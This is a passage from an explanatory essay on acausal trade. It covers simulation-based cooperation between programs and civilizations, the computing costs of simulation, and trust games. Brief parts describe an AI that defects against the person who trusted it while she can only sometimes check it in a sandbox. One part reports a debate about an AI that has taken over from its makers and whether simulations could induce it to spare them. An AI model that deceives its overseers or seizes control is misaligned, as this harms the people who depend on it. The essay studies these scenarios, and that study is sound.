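which simplifies to p ≥ c/b. In the running example p must be at least 1/3. The mean number of nested simulations is p/(1 − p), so half a simulation on average is enough, as it was for FairBot. The credence needed is higher than the 1/4 that B needed when only A was simulating, because an agent that sets off a round of defection also spares its real counterpart the cost of cooperating.

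An agent about to choose knows how many simulations lie beneath it, and only one point in the chain has that number beneath it. Generalised thirding and generalised double halving therefore give the same credences, so the dispute between halvers and thirders doesn't arise here.

Because of this equivalence, the *folk theorem* for repeated games also applies. If p is high enough, the players can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. Full cooperation is one such outcome, but others are lopsided enough to amount to extortion, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Nested simulation therefore makes cooperation possible, but the theorem gives no reason to expect two strangers to settle on it.

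Cooperation depends on no agent ever being sure that it is at the top. Suppose the device always runs exactly three nested simulations and the agents know this. An agent who has watched three knows that it is real, so it defects. An agent who has watched two knows that the agents above it will defect whatever it does, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies to every agent below. Making the number of simulations random doesn't help if there is still a fixed limit. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 but the device never runs more than three, an agent who has watched three still knows that it is real, and the same reasoning leads every agent to defect.

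Every real civilization has finite computing power, but this does not by itself rule out the method, because the unravelling happens only if the agents know the limit. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a human overseer who has to pull a lever for each new simulation and will lose patience at some unpredictable point. Cooperation can survive this kind of ending as long as another simulation always remains likely enough.

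A joint simulation also needs someone to run it. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does. They authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them, and she runs the recursive simulation on programs they have sent her. Two civilizations that can never exchange a signal have no such third party, so each must run its own simulation.

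### Three or more parties

A universe large enough to contain B probably contains other possible partners, and FairBot can't simply simulate all of them. Suppose A, B and a third civilization each cooperate blindly with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the others. Each run starts 2 × (1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is 1 percent, that average is 1.98, and the tenth level has more than 900 runs on average.

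Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that such a process may never end. If h is the probability that a run finishes, then

h = ε + (1 − ε)·h²,

since a run finishes either by stopping at once or by starting two others that both finish. When ε is below 1/2, the probability is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 1 percent this is 1/99, hardly better than the chance that the process stops before it has simulated anyone.

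Each party can avoid this by simulating just one of the others, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues find that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which one player's defection hurts everyone, as long as ε is at most 1/3. The method fails when players need to punish a specific player. A player who simulates only B and sees B defect can't tell whether B defected unprovoked or was punishing someone else.

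Their solution is to make all the simulations stop at the same depth. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and finds the first number below ε. If that number is at the head of the list, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each level of simulation brings the same number closer to the head, so no run can go deeper than that number's place in the original list. Nothing in a shortened list shows that numbers have been removed, so a program can't detect from its list that it is simulated.

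The number of runs still multiplies at each level, and without further changes the expected running time is infinite. But most runs are duplicates. With three programs there are only three different runs at each level, so a computer that stores results and looks them up needs about 3 × 99 = 297 runs on average when ε is 1 percent. An earlier paper, *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), also made simulations of several players end together, using a shared randomising device.

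Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for any number of players when the programs share a list. If each program has only a private list, the simulations still end, because a program can pass its own list to every program it simulates. But different programs' simulations may then produce different results, so the programs may fail to coordinate.

The paper illustrates this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, she gets 14 and the others get nothing. The others can prevent this only by both hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. Suppose pirate 1 defects three-quarters of the time, depending on her private random numbers. Each of the other pirates sees her defect in at most three-quarters of his simulations, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers only about nine times in sixteen. She then averages 10.75 pieces,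 more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If they respond by defecting instead, she still averages more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three cooperating.

This matters less for acausal trade than it may seem, because the paper also proves that private randomness is enough for a folk theorem when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The running example has this form, and an exchange of gifts among a thousand civilizations could too. The pirates' problem would return if a punishment worked only when several civilizations carried it out together, or if B valued a second civilization's paperclips less than the first's.

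Causally separated parties probably couldn't share random numbers at all. The digits of a mathematical constant such as pi look random and are the same everywhere, but anyone can calculate them. The real A would recognise its list as the one that starts at the agreed digit, and a simulated A would notice that some digits were missing, so there would again be a known last level. Two galaxies that can no longer signal to each other might still both have received light from the same flickering quasar long ago, and parties there could use a record of the flickers as their random numbers. A simulated party has to take its sky from the simulator, so it couldn't check that record by calculation. Parties in separate universes have no such shared source.

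A common source would also be useless unless everyone picked the same one and read it in the same way. Filan raises this worry about Earth, which has many public sources of randomness. Oesterheld agrees that having to coordinate is a drawback of the newer method, but thinks that small mismatches do limited damage. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt but no longer exactly match a repeated game. If they use different sources, they are back to private randomness.

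### Arguments instead of simulations

Agents might also avoid the regress by proving things about each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program cooperates, and otherwise defect. Each program's choice depends on the other's, as with two simulators running each other, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem resolves the circularity. By this theorem, if a formal system such as the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

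If the statement "both programs cooperate" is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself, so both programs cooperate. A search for proofs could in principle go on for ever, but the researcher Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when the programs consider only proofs up to some sufficiently large length.

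Critch has since argued that simulation is an inefficient way for distant civilizations to reach agreements. He thinks they would need much less computing to reason about each other using arguments, because an argument can refer to itself without setting off an endless series of further arguments. He points to a related result, Payor's lemma, whose proof takes six lines.

The argument is convincing against unlimited nesting, but the methods described above also avoid that, and they can require little extra computation. In the running example, FairBot needs as little as half a nested run on average. Filan objects more narrowly that FairBot's running time grows as ε shrinks, while the computation needed for a proof stays the same. Oesterheld accepts that some computation is wasted, but suggests that a clever compiler could remove most of the waste. If it recognised that two FairBots were about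 to call each other, it could draw the depth of the chain at random, or output "cooperate", without running anything. That still leaves the computation for the outermost simulation, and whether a proof would take less depends on how hard it is to prove things about the other party.

Proving what a mind will do may be very hard for many minds. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network could be difficult or impossible, whereas a simulator only has to run it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, makes a similar point about arbitrary programs, though it notes that simulations can take a long time. In acausal trade, A also lacks B's code, so it could only prove things about a version of B it had inferred. Critch's case is stronger if "argument" includes informal reasoning about what most civilizations would accept, but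 then the conclusion is only as reliable as that reasoning.

A and B don't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld proves that FairBot and the proof-based programs cooperate with each other. FairBot either cooperates blindly or copies its opponent, so a proof-based program can easily prove that if it cooperates, FairBot will too. By Löb's theorem, both then cooperate. The exception is PrudentBot, a cautious program that also requires proof that its partner usually defects against unconditional defectors. FairBot defects against them with probability 1 − ε. If PrudentBot requires 90 percent, FairBot must keep ε to 10 percent or less, which means an average of at least nine nested runs. A FairBot that set ε at 2/3 to save computation would defect too rarely to meet that requirement.

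Readers of Critch's argument have defended simulation in two ways. The first is that reasoning and simulation probably both have diminishing returns, so a civilization that learned most of what it needed from argument might still find a few simulations worth running. The second is that simulations can change how causal decision theorists behave. The reader who made this point was unsure how much it mattered, but it could matter a good deal if Neal is right that a prediction made without a simulation contains nobody the chooser could be. A proof about B, for example, contains no instance of B. The argument about diminishing returns is weaker because it makes some simulation plausible without showing how much to expect.

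The other reply is that nobody needs to nest simulations. When the simulated B runs A, A's computer can supply a stored result instead. Cooper and colleagues' method shows that this can save an enormous amount of work, but their stored results come from runs the computer has already done. If A has no earlier run to draw on, it has to fill in an answer, and either answer would turn out to be correct. If A fills in "A cooperates", the simulated B tends animals, and A then makes paperclips. If A fills in "A defects", the simulated B leaves the animals alone, and A keeps its metal.

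Storing results therefore removes the extra computation that nesting requires, but it doesn't determine which of the two outcomes the parties reach. FairBot determines the outcome by cooperating whenever the chain of simulations stops. Proof-based programs do so by looking for a proof of cooperation. As Oesterheld tells Filan, two programs built the same way but looking for a proof of defection would find one and defect.

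## What a simulation costs and when it pays

Each time a civilization simulates a possible partner's decision process, it uses energy and computing time that it could have used for its own aims. The amount depends mostly on whether the simulation has to reproduce only the partner's minds or also the physical world around them.

### The cost of running minds

The two best-known estimates of the human brain's computing power come from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). The first takes the computation needed to imitate a piece of nervous tissue in the retina, which engineers have already done, and scales it up to the whole brain, giving about 10^14 operations per second. The second uses the number of synapses and how often they fire, and gives 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second. Simulating what the senses take in adds almost no computation, because they carry at most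 about 10^8 bits per second.

Bostrom uses an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet, built on design principles engineers already understand, could perform 10^42 operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a far higher theoretical limit of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a single kilogram of matter.

Bostrom then assumes that 100 billion humans have lived for 50 years each, at 30 million seconds to the year. That makes 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, or between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations. (Bostrom gives 10^33 to 10^36, about a fifteenth of the product of these figures.) Even at the higher total, the planet-sized computer could run the whole mental history of humanity more than 60,000 times a second.

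A trade requires simulating much less than a whole history. Suppose a billion of B's minds spend a year debating whether to tend animals, and each takes as much computation to run as a human mind. At 10^17 operations per second each, the debate takes 3 × 10^33 operations, which A's computer could do in three billionths of a second.

But this assumes that B thinks with brains. If B can simulate A, it has enormous computers of its own, and its decision may depend on what they calculate. If B has a computer as fast as A's and spends a year working out what A would do, A needs about a year to run B step by step, unless it can find a model that gives the same answer with less computation. Bostrom concedes that simulating even one civilization at this stage might take a prohibitive amount of computing power. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that simulators could prevent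 simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, or end them soon after they start to. That might suit someone who wants to watch human history, but A would be stopping B just as B began the calculations that A wants to know about.

### The cost of running physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza reaches far higher figures. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks how much energy it would take to simulate a world in physical detail. The calculation starts from a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a region of radius R containing energy E, the limit is

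2πER/(ħc_light · ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c_light is the speed of light. Erasing one bit releases at least kT · ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Vazza sets T at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, and multiplies the number of bits by the cost of each.

| What is simulated | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy needed to encode them |
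|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10^−33 cm | 3.5 × 10^124 | About 3 × 10^30 times the energy the visible universe contains |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10^−33 cm | 9.8 × 10^74 | About half of what a cluster of several hundred thousand stars would yield if converted entirely into energy |
| The Earth in less detail | 1.2 × 10^−21 cm | 1.7 × 10^51 | About two minutes of the Sun's output |

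The level of detail in the last row comes from neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet. The most energetic one detected so far had an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts, and Vazza argues that a coarser simulation would conflict with that observation. An advanced civilization might be able to gather enough energy to set up this simulation, but it would run extremely slowly because it has to advance in steps of 4 × 10^−32 seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest computer possible, would need between 14 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. Vazza also tries steps of 10^−20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured. One simulated second then takes between 40 seconds and almost three hours, and keeping up with real time could take as much power as the brightest quasars give out.

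These figures are hard to compare with Bostrom's because his are in operations, not bits and energy. But if each operation in humanity's mental history erased a single bit at Vazza's minimum energy, simulating the whole history would take about as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in four and a half days. Real operations would erase more bits, and real computers are far less efficient. Even so, simulating the less detailed Earth would require a hundred trillion bits of storage for every operation in that history, before the simulation ran its first step.

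The gap comes from how much detail each simulation includes. Bostrom's needs only enough that its inhabitants don't notice anything wrong. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress distant stars, and fill in the microscopic world when someone looks through an electron microscope. If someone does notice an error, the simulator can edit their memory or go back a few seconds and try again. Bostrom's FAQ says that critiques like Vazza's, which assume a fully comprehensive simulation, "miss the point".

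Vazza accepts that these limits don't rule out simulating a single brain. But people who share a world have to agree on what they observe, and Vazza argues that once they start doing physical experiments, this soon requires a very detailed model of the planet. Edge and Brown (2026) replied with a commentary in the same journal. An accompanying post, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, objects that Vazza asserts the need for so much detail without arguing for it, and that a simulated world needs to be consistent only where someone checks. Vazza (2026) responded on Mastodon in April 2026, "I stand by my take."

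Bostrom's standard is more relevant to acausal trade. A neutrino's path through a planet affects B's decision only through a detector reading, and A could make up a plausible reading with almost no computation. Computers are harder to fake, as Bostrom recognises, because people can check a computer's results independently, so a simulation may have to represent computers down to the individual logic elements. A can therefore skip most of the physics of B's world but not the calculations that B relies on.

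The energy needed for a simulation may also differ between the two sides. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes by randomly varying six physical constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. In some of them, a computer could run the less detailed Earth in real time on roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Vazza doesn't try to say whether any of these universes could contain life. If A and B live under different physical laws, one might have enough energy to fully simulate the other, while the other could run only a rough model in return.

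### What the information is worth

Even a simulation that takes few resources is a waste if the result wouldn't change what the simulator does. Kovařík and colleagues make this precise with what they call a *simulation game*. This is an ordinary two-player game in which one player can also give up a fixed amount of payoff, k, to find out exactly what the other will do and then choose the best response. The other player doesn't know whether this has happened, or at least can't react to it. I use k because c already stands for the payoff a player loses by cooperating.

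The *value of information* is how much better the simulator expects to do, before paying the price, if it can see the other player's action before choosing. If the other player takes action y with probability π(y), and the simulator gets u(x, y) from responding with x, the value of information is

Σ π(y) · max u(x, y) − max Σ π(y) · u(x, y),

where the sums are over the other player's actions and each maximum is over the simulator's own. In the first term the simulator picks the best x for each y, and in the second it has to pick one x for all of them. Simulating is worth the price only if this difference is at least k. In an equilibrium where the simulator sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't, the two must be exactly equal, because otherwise it would do better to choose one or the other every time.

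### The trust game

Alice's decision about whether to let Bobble's AI manage her savings is a game of this kind. She can also pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox. These are the payoffs to Alice and Bobble, in thousands of dollars.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

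Without the last row, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out and both get nothing. The sandbox doesn't completely solve this problem. If Alice always simulated Bobble, it would always cooperate, but then she would be paying $7,000 to learn what she already knew, so she would rather trust it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. They can do business in equilibrium only if both are somewhat unpredictable.

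Suppose Bobble's AI defects with probability d. If Alice trusts it without simulating it, she expects 25(1 − d) − 100d. If she simulates it, she avoids the loss of 100 but gives up 7 to run the simulation, so she expects 25(1 − d) − 7. The two are equal when 100d = 7, that is, when Bobble's AI defects 7 percent of the time.

If Alice knew what the AI would do, she would expect 0.93 × 25 = 23.25. Without knowing, her best choice is to trust, which is worth 23.25 − 7 = 16.25. The information is then worth 7, which is exactly the price.

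Now suppose Alice trusts blindly with probability t and simulates the rest of the time. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whichever she does. By defecting, it gets 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The expected payoffs are equal when 150t = 25, so Alice trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and simulates 5/6 of the time.

In this equilibrium, Alice expects to make $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, compared with nothing for either if she walks out. Bobble robs her in about 1.2 percent of cases. Bobble makes as much as it would if Alice could trust it completely, but Alice makes $8,750 less, so Alice, as the simulator, bears the whole cost of the lack of trust.

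In another equilibrium, simulation makes no difference. If Bobble defects at least 72 percent of the time, Alice's expected gain from simulating doesn't cover the cost, so she walks out. Since she walks out whatever Bobble does, Bobble has no reason to change. The option to simulate makes trust possible here but doesn't guarantee it.

### Cheaper simulation doesn't mean more simulation

If the price of a simulation falls from $7,000 to $1,000, Alice still simulates 5/6 of the time. Her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs of 25 and 150 haven't changed. But Bobble defects less often. At a price of k thousand dollars, it defects k percent of the time, so the rate falls from 7 percent to 1 percent. Alice's expected profit is 25 − 1.25k thousand dollars, which rises from $16,250 to $23,750.

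Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the price of simulation changes, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's changes in proportion. The exceptions are a limited number of prices at which the equilibrium changes abruptly. In the trust game, one of these prices is $20,000. Above it, Alice can't profit from simulating, and only the equilibria in which she walks out remain.

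If a simulation took little computing time, even a small risk of defection would justify running one. Faster computers might therefore make a civilization's partners more honest, and wouldn't necessarily lead it to simulate them more often.

### When simulation leaves both sides worse off

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can always make both players better off if it uses few enough resources and the only obstacle is that the simulator can't trust the other player. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In some other games, simulation can harm both players.

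Being able to simulate a partner easily can leave both players worse off. In one example, the first player proposes a joint startup that would earn each of them 100. If the second player accepts, they put their share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first player can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess gives the first player 200 and leaves the second with −10. A wrong guess sends the first player to jail, and they lose 999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so guessing isn't worthwhile and the two can safely work together. But if the first player can easily simulate the second choosing a password, they will steal the money. The second player knows this and turns down the startup, so neither earns the 100.

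The same paper describes a game in which the players can profit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. The deal is unfair to one player if that player never simulates, and unfair to the other if the first always does. Either can refuse to take part, so both will play only if the cost leads the first player to simulate sometimes but not too often.

A and B are too far apart to steal from each other, but a simulation detailed enough to show A whether B would tend animals could also show A much else about B. Whether B should want A to be able to run such a simulation depends on what A might do with that other information.

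### Partners who randomise

So far the simulation has shown Alice exactly what the AI will do. But an AI could base its choice on a source of randomness that no one else can predict, and a simulation would then reveal only the probability of each choice. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. For example, if a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, learning those probabilities doesn't help anyone beat it.

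Their version of the trust game has slightly different numbers. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, who uses a robot to handle the money. If the robot cooperates, each makes $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. She can analyse the robot for $2,000. Suppose Bob plans to use a robot that always cooperates. He could switch to one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and Alice would still trust it, because on average she would make money. The same reasoning applies to a robot that cooperates 98 percent of the time, and so on.

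Alice breaks even on the loan if the robot cooperates 83.3 percent of the time, so Bob can go as low as 83.5 percent. This raises his expected profit from $20,000 to $33,200 if she trusts the robot. Her expected profit from the loan is $200, which doesn't cover the $2,000 analysis. Bob doesn't have to leave her enough to cover it, because she has already spent that money by the time she decides whether to trust the robot. Knowing this, she never pays for the analysis. If she trusted blindly, Bob would use a robot that always defects, so she walks out, as she would if she couldn't simulate at all.

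Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has a safer way to invest. Suppose she can trust Bob partially. Each then makes $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 to him if it defects. If she finds the robot cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, she will choose partial trust over full trust. Bob makes more when she trusts him fully, so he has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate from falling below that level.

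In equilibrium, Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates about 88 percent of the time, but occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and otherwise trusts Bob partially without simulating. When a simulation costs $2,000, Bob sends the defecting robot 8 percent of the time. Alice makes about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,000.

Randomness also solves the password problem, because a simulation that reveals only probabilities can't predict a randomly generated password. The two players can therefore go ahead with their startup. The paper proves that in some games this weaker kind of simulation makes both players better off and exact prediction does not.

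### Why a trade needs a conditional policy

Alice trusts an AI she has seen cooperate because trusting it makes her money, but A has no such reason to make paperclips. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always chooses its best response to what it sees, and they acknowledge that this limits where their results apply. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, A's best response is to defect whatever B does. If B cooperates with probability p, A's expected payoff from defecting is 3p with or without a simulation. The value of information is therefore 3p − 3p = 0.

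This simulator wouldn't spend even the smallest amount of resources on a simulation. If it could run one without using any, it would see what B was going to do and then defect. B can predict this, so B defects too.

To trade, A needs to follow a conditional policy and have a reason to keep following it after seeing B cooperate. If A is a causal reasoner, the chance that it is in a simulation can provide that reason, but only if A, unlike the agents at the screen, still doesn't know whether it is simulated after watching B.

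If A keeps to a conditional policy, simulations become valuable. Suppose a fraction r of possible partners cooperate with anyone who would cooperate with them, and the rest always defect. With a simulation, A cooperates only with the first kind and expects r(b − c), which is 2r in the running example. Without one, A can cooperate with everyone and expect 3r − 1, or cooperate with no one and get 0. The simulation therefore raises A's expected payoff by 2r if r is below 1/3, and by 1 − r if it is above.

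The simulation's value peaks at 2/3 of what A gives up to cooperate, when a third of possible counterparties are willing to cooperate. If only 1 percent are, the value is 0.02, or a fiftieth of what A gives up. That may still be far more than the resources the simulation uses. If cooperating means giving up a star's worth of material, a fiftieth of that would be enough for a great deal of computing.

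A conditional policy also discourages B from randomising so that it cooperates slightly less often. Alice can't credibly refuse a robot that cooperates 99 percent of the time, but A can respond to small reductions by running B once and copying what the simulated B does, as FairBot would. If B cooperates with probability p, so does A, and B's expected payoff is 3p − p = 2p. Dropping from 100 percent to 99 percent therefore lowers B's expected payoff from 2 to 1.98. A only has to reproduce the probabilities in B's decision, not the random outcome in B's own world.

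A can also save computation by simulating B only some of the time and cooperating without checking the rest of the time. The limit that applied to FairBot still holds, so A has to simulate at least 1/3 of the time in the running example, but only about 1 percent of the time when b is 99 times c. Like Alice, A might be tempted to stop simulating once B is cooperating, but B's simulation of A would then show that A no longer checked, and B could defect without losing its paperclips.

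## Choosing whom to simulate

So far, A has started out knowing about B, because Alice had part of the source code of Bobble's AI. A real civilization looking for partners beyond its reach would have to start by guessing who is out there.

### Partners with a shared past

In 2026 a forum commenter described a case in which agents need to do little guessing about their possible partners. Several factions on Earth can't agree on what to do with outer space. To avoid a war, they divide it up, and each sends probes to its own region with AI agents that carry its values. When the agents arrive, they turn much of the matter and energy of nearby stars into computers, at first only to work out how best to pursue their own goals. By the time they simulate one another, the expansion of space has put the regions out of each other's reach, though each agent may still have old light from the other regions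 and know roughly what they contain.

Suppose a faction that cares about animals has ended up among metal-rich asteroids, and a faction that likes paperclips has ended up among planets with life. Both would be better off if they had swapped regions. They can get much the same result if each pursues the other's goals in its own region, and each will do so if it concludes from its simulations that the other is likely enough to do the same.

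These agents know that their counterparties exist and what values they started with. The commenter admitted that the scenario was convoluted and designed to favour trade. The commenter meant it only to show that acausal trade could make sense in some situations, and thought that the limits of simulation might well rule out trade between universes.

### Civilizations no one has seen

Without a shared past, A has to reason from physics. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) argues that very advanced civilizations probably exist elsewhere, though no one has observed any. If space is flat or open, much the same everywhere, and doesn't loop back on itself, it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilizations. Some theories of the early universe predict a vast number of other universes, and string theory seems to allow for them. But Bostrom thinks the part of the universe that humans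 can see may well contain no one else.

Being smarter helps with almost any goal, so agents of many kinds will try to become smarter. The acausal trade entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, suggests that a superintelligence could infer from this that others like it tend to exist.

Working out what possible partners want is harder. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, looks for clues in biological and cultural evolution, which may shape minds elsewhere as they have shaped human ones. He claims only that this gives "at least weak evidence" about the values of distant agents. A can still rule out as partners any agents that care only about their own part of the multiverse.

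Candidates also need to have goals different from A's. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists diminishing returns as one source of gains from trade. Once A has looked after most of the animals within its reach, more effort on animals achieves little, while the same effort could make many paperclips. Bostrom considers the possibility that advanced societies converge on the same values, or that most AIs that escape their makers' intentions end up with the same goal. If so, A could guess other civilizations' values more easily but would have less reason to trade with them.

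### How much weight to give each kind

A has to decide how to divide its simulations among the kinds of civilization that might exist. The right division depends on both how common each kind is and how willing its members are to trade. Suppose one kind is a thousand times as common as another, but only one in 10,000 of its members would trade, compared with one in five of the rarer kind. The rarer kind then contains twice as many trading partners.

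A simulator may also consider a possible partner's resources. The forum post *Our Reality* describes a hypothetical paperclip-making AI that simulates Earth to learn what other superintelligences it will encounter. The AI gives more weight to advanced civilizations that appeared when the universe was young, and simulates them more often.

"More common" needs explaining in an infinite universe, which may contain infinitely many civilizations of every kind. In his talk *Why Now?* (2012), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn points out that one could then pair off rare experiences with common ones and conclude that there are equally many of each. He answers that people lose lotteries far more often than they win, so either the multiverse is finite or frequency matters even in an infinite one. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics assigns weights to branches, and Bostrom notes that low-weight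 branches perhaps shouldn't count for much, however many civilizations they contain.

A and B must still decide what to count when comparing possible partners. Bostrom discusses how much say each civilization might have in norms that all of them share, and his options include one vote per person, one per civilization and one per joule of free energy. The same options arise in choosing whom to simulate. If A counts civilizations and B counts energy, A may spend its effort on small civilizations unlike any B has considered, while B looks only for civilizations with vast amounts of energy.

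### Hitting a civilization that exists

A's guesses may all be plausible without matching any real civilization. The AI researcher Nate Soares raised this problem in a dispute over *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a forum post about whether simulations could help humans survive an AI takeover. Under the proposal, civilizations that had kept control of their AIs would simulate AIs that had taken over and reward those that spared their makers.

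Soares compares the rewarding civilizations' task to describing a gas that was once squeezed into a corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Anyone can write down a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if the laws of physics ran backwards. Similarly, if the simulators' guesses are spread over 2^N times as many possibilities as the real civilizations are, only about one guess in 2^N is right. If N is 20, that is about one in a million.

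The reply was that the simulators don't need to guess correctly which AIs exist. A real AI and a simulated one might differ in their code, their history and the world around them, and one might want paperclips while the other wants corkscrews. Each knows that if it is simulated, giving up a planet will gain it ten planets in the real world, and that if it is real, it will only lose the planet. Neither can tell which it is, so both should give up a planet, even though the simulators never guessed that the real AI existed.

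Soares objected that an AI shouldn't think it so likely that it is simulated. The simulators could have chosen any of a vast number of worlds, so the probability that they chose this one is tiny. The other side answered that the AI is no better than its simulators at telling which worlds are real, so its own world is just as improbable if it is real as if it is simulated. If half of all civilizations keep control of their AIs, and each of those runs two simulations of a takeover, then two-thirds of the AIs that take over are simulated, and an AI in this position should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. The two sides didn't reach agreement, and both offered to bet $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges.

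Even if the reply is right, bad guesses about which civilizations exist waste much of the benefit. A would make corkscrews for a civilization that exists only in its computer, and no one in the real world would be better off.

### Too many to simulate

Even if A could guess well, it would have far too many candidates to simulate. In May 2026 a commenter raised this problem under a post by the researcher Tom Davidson, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. Since civilizations can't simulate everyone, they would have to simulate a sample and use the statistics to decide how to trade. But then a civilization could benefit from what others give without giving anything itself, because most of them would never have simulated it in particular. The commenter thought this might make trade break down altogether.

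Suppose there are 10^12 civilizations and each simulates 10^6 others, chosen at random. The probability that civilization A simulates civilization B is 10^−6, and the probability that they simulate each other is 10^−12. On average, only one of the million civilizations that A simulates also simulates A, and more than a third of civilizations have no such partner.

Now suppose that each civilization helps everyone equally, in proportion to the rate of cooperation in its sample. If B stops cooperating, each of the million civilizations that simulate B sees that rate fall by a millionth and gives a millionth less. Together they withhold as much as one civilization would normally give. But that loss is spread over all 10^12 civilizations, so B loses only b/10^12 by defecting, while it saves c. In the running example, B saves 1 and loses three trillionths.

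According to a reply in the same discussion, if every civilization simulates a million others, then each one is simulated by a million civilizations on average. A could therefore give only to civilizations that it has simulated and seen being generous to the ones they simulate. Suppose A divides its help into a million equal parts, one for each civilization in its sample. If B cooperates, it then gets b/10^6 from each of about a million simulators, or about b in total. The number of simulators varies by chance, but typically by only about a thousand, or 0.1 percent.

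| Whom each civilization helps | What B gains from others by cooperating | What B gives up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to the cooperation in its sample | 0.000000000003 | 1 | About −1 |
| Only those it simulates that also simulate and help it | 0.000003 on average | 0.000001 on average | 0.000002 |
| Those it simulates and sees treating their own samples well | 3 | 1 | 2 |

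The last rule restores the gain of b − c that A and B had when they were alone. It works even though almost none of the civilizations that help B get anything from B. Similarly, people sometimes help a stranger who has a reputation for helping others.

### Checking how others behave

But reputations are easier to learn on Earth than through simulation. A can only find out how B treats the civilizations it simulates by letting the simulated B run its own simulations. If A runs a million simulations and each contains a million more, that makes 10^12, which is as many as there are civilizations. A might as well use that number of simulations to simulate every civilization once.

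A could save most of this work by looking at only one of the civilizations in B's sample. But if A sees B refuse to help C, it won't know whether B is selfish or C deserved it. To find out, A has to look at how C treats someone else, and so on. Random stops can end this chain, as they do for FairBot. A can then tell a punishment from an unprovoked defection by using strategies that respond to what nested simulations show, like those that Kovařík and colleagues study, but it still has to examine each candidate in some depth.

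As a shortcut, the reply also suggests that A add its own universe to the simulations that the simulated B runs. This can't guarantee two-way trade, which was its purpose, because the real B still draws its own sample and will almost certainly miss A. But A knows how A itself behaves, so if the simulated B refuses to help A, A can tell whether the refusal was deserved. And if many simulators do this, B has a reason to treat everyone in its sample well, since any of them might be simulating B. The shortcut requires that B be unable to tell that A has tampered with the sample.

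No civilization has to follow these rules. If every other civilization gave nothing, A would see no generosity in its sample and would give nothing either, so universal selfishness is also stable. The reply left open whether civilizations would reach the better outcome.

### Trading with clusters

Another approach is to trade with whole groups of similar civilizations. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Richard Ngo imagines a future science of how civilizations develop, which he calls "psychohistory" after the science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. It would start from a single example, human history. Researchers could test its theories using simulations and any aliens that humans met. Early theories might cover only species much like humans, while later ones might extend to life on very different planets and eventually to life under other laws of physics.

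Ngo argues that such a science may be possible even for civilizations that span galaxies, because a few principles often explain a great deal about systems of many interacting agents, as in evolution and economics. Large civilizations may also be modular, so that events in one galaxy have little effect on the next.

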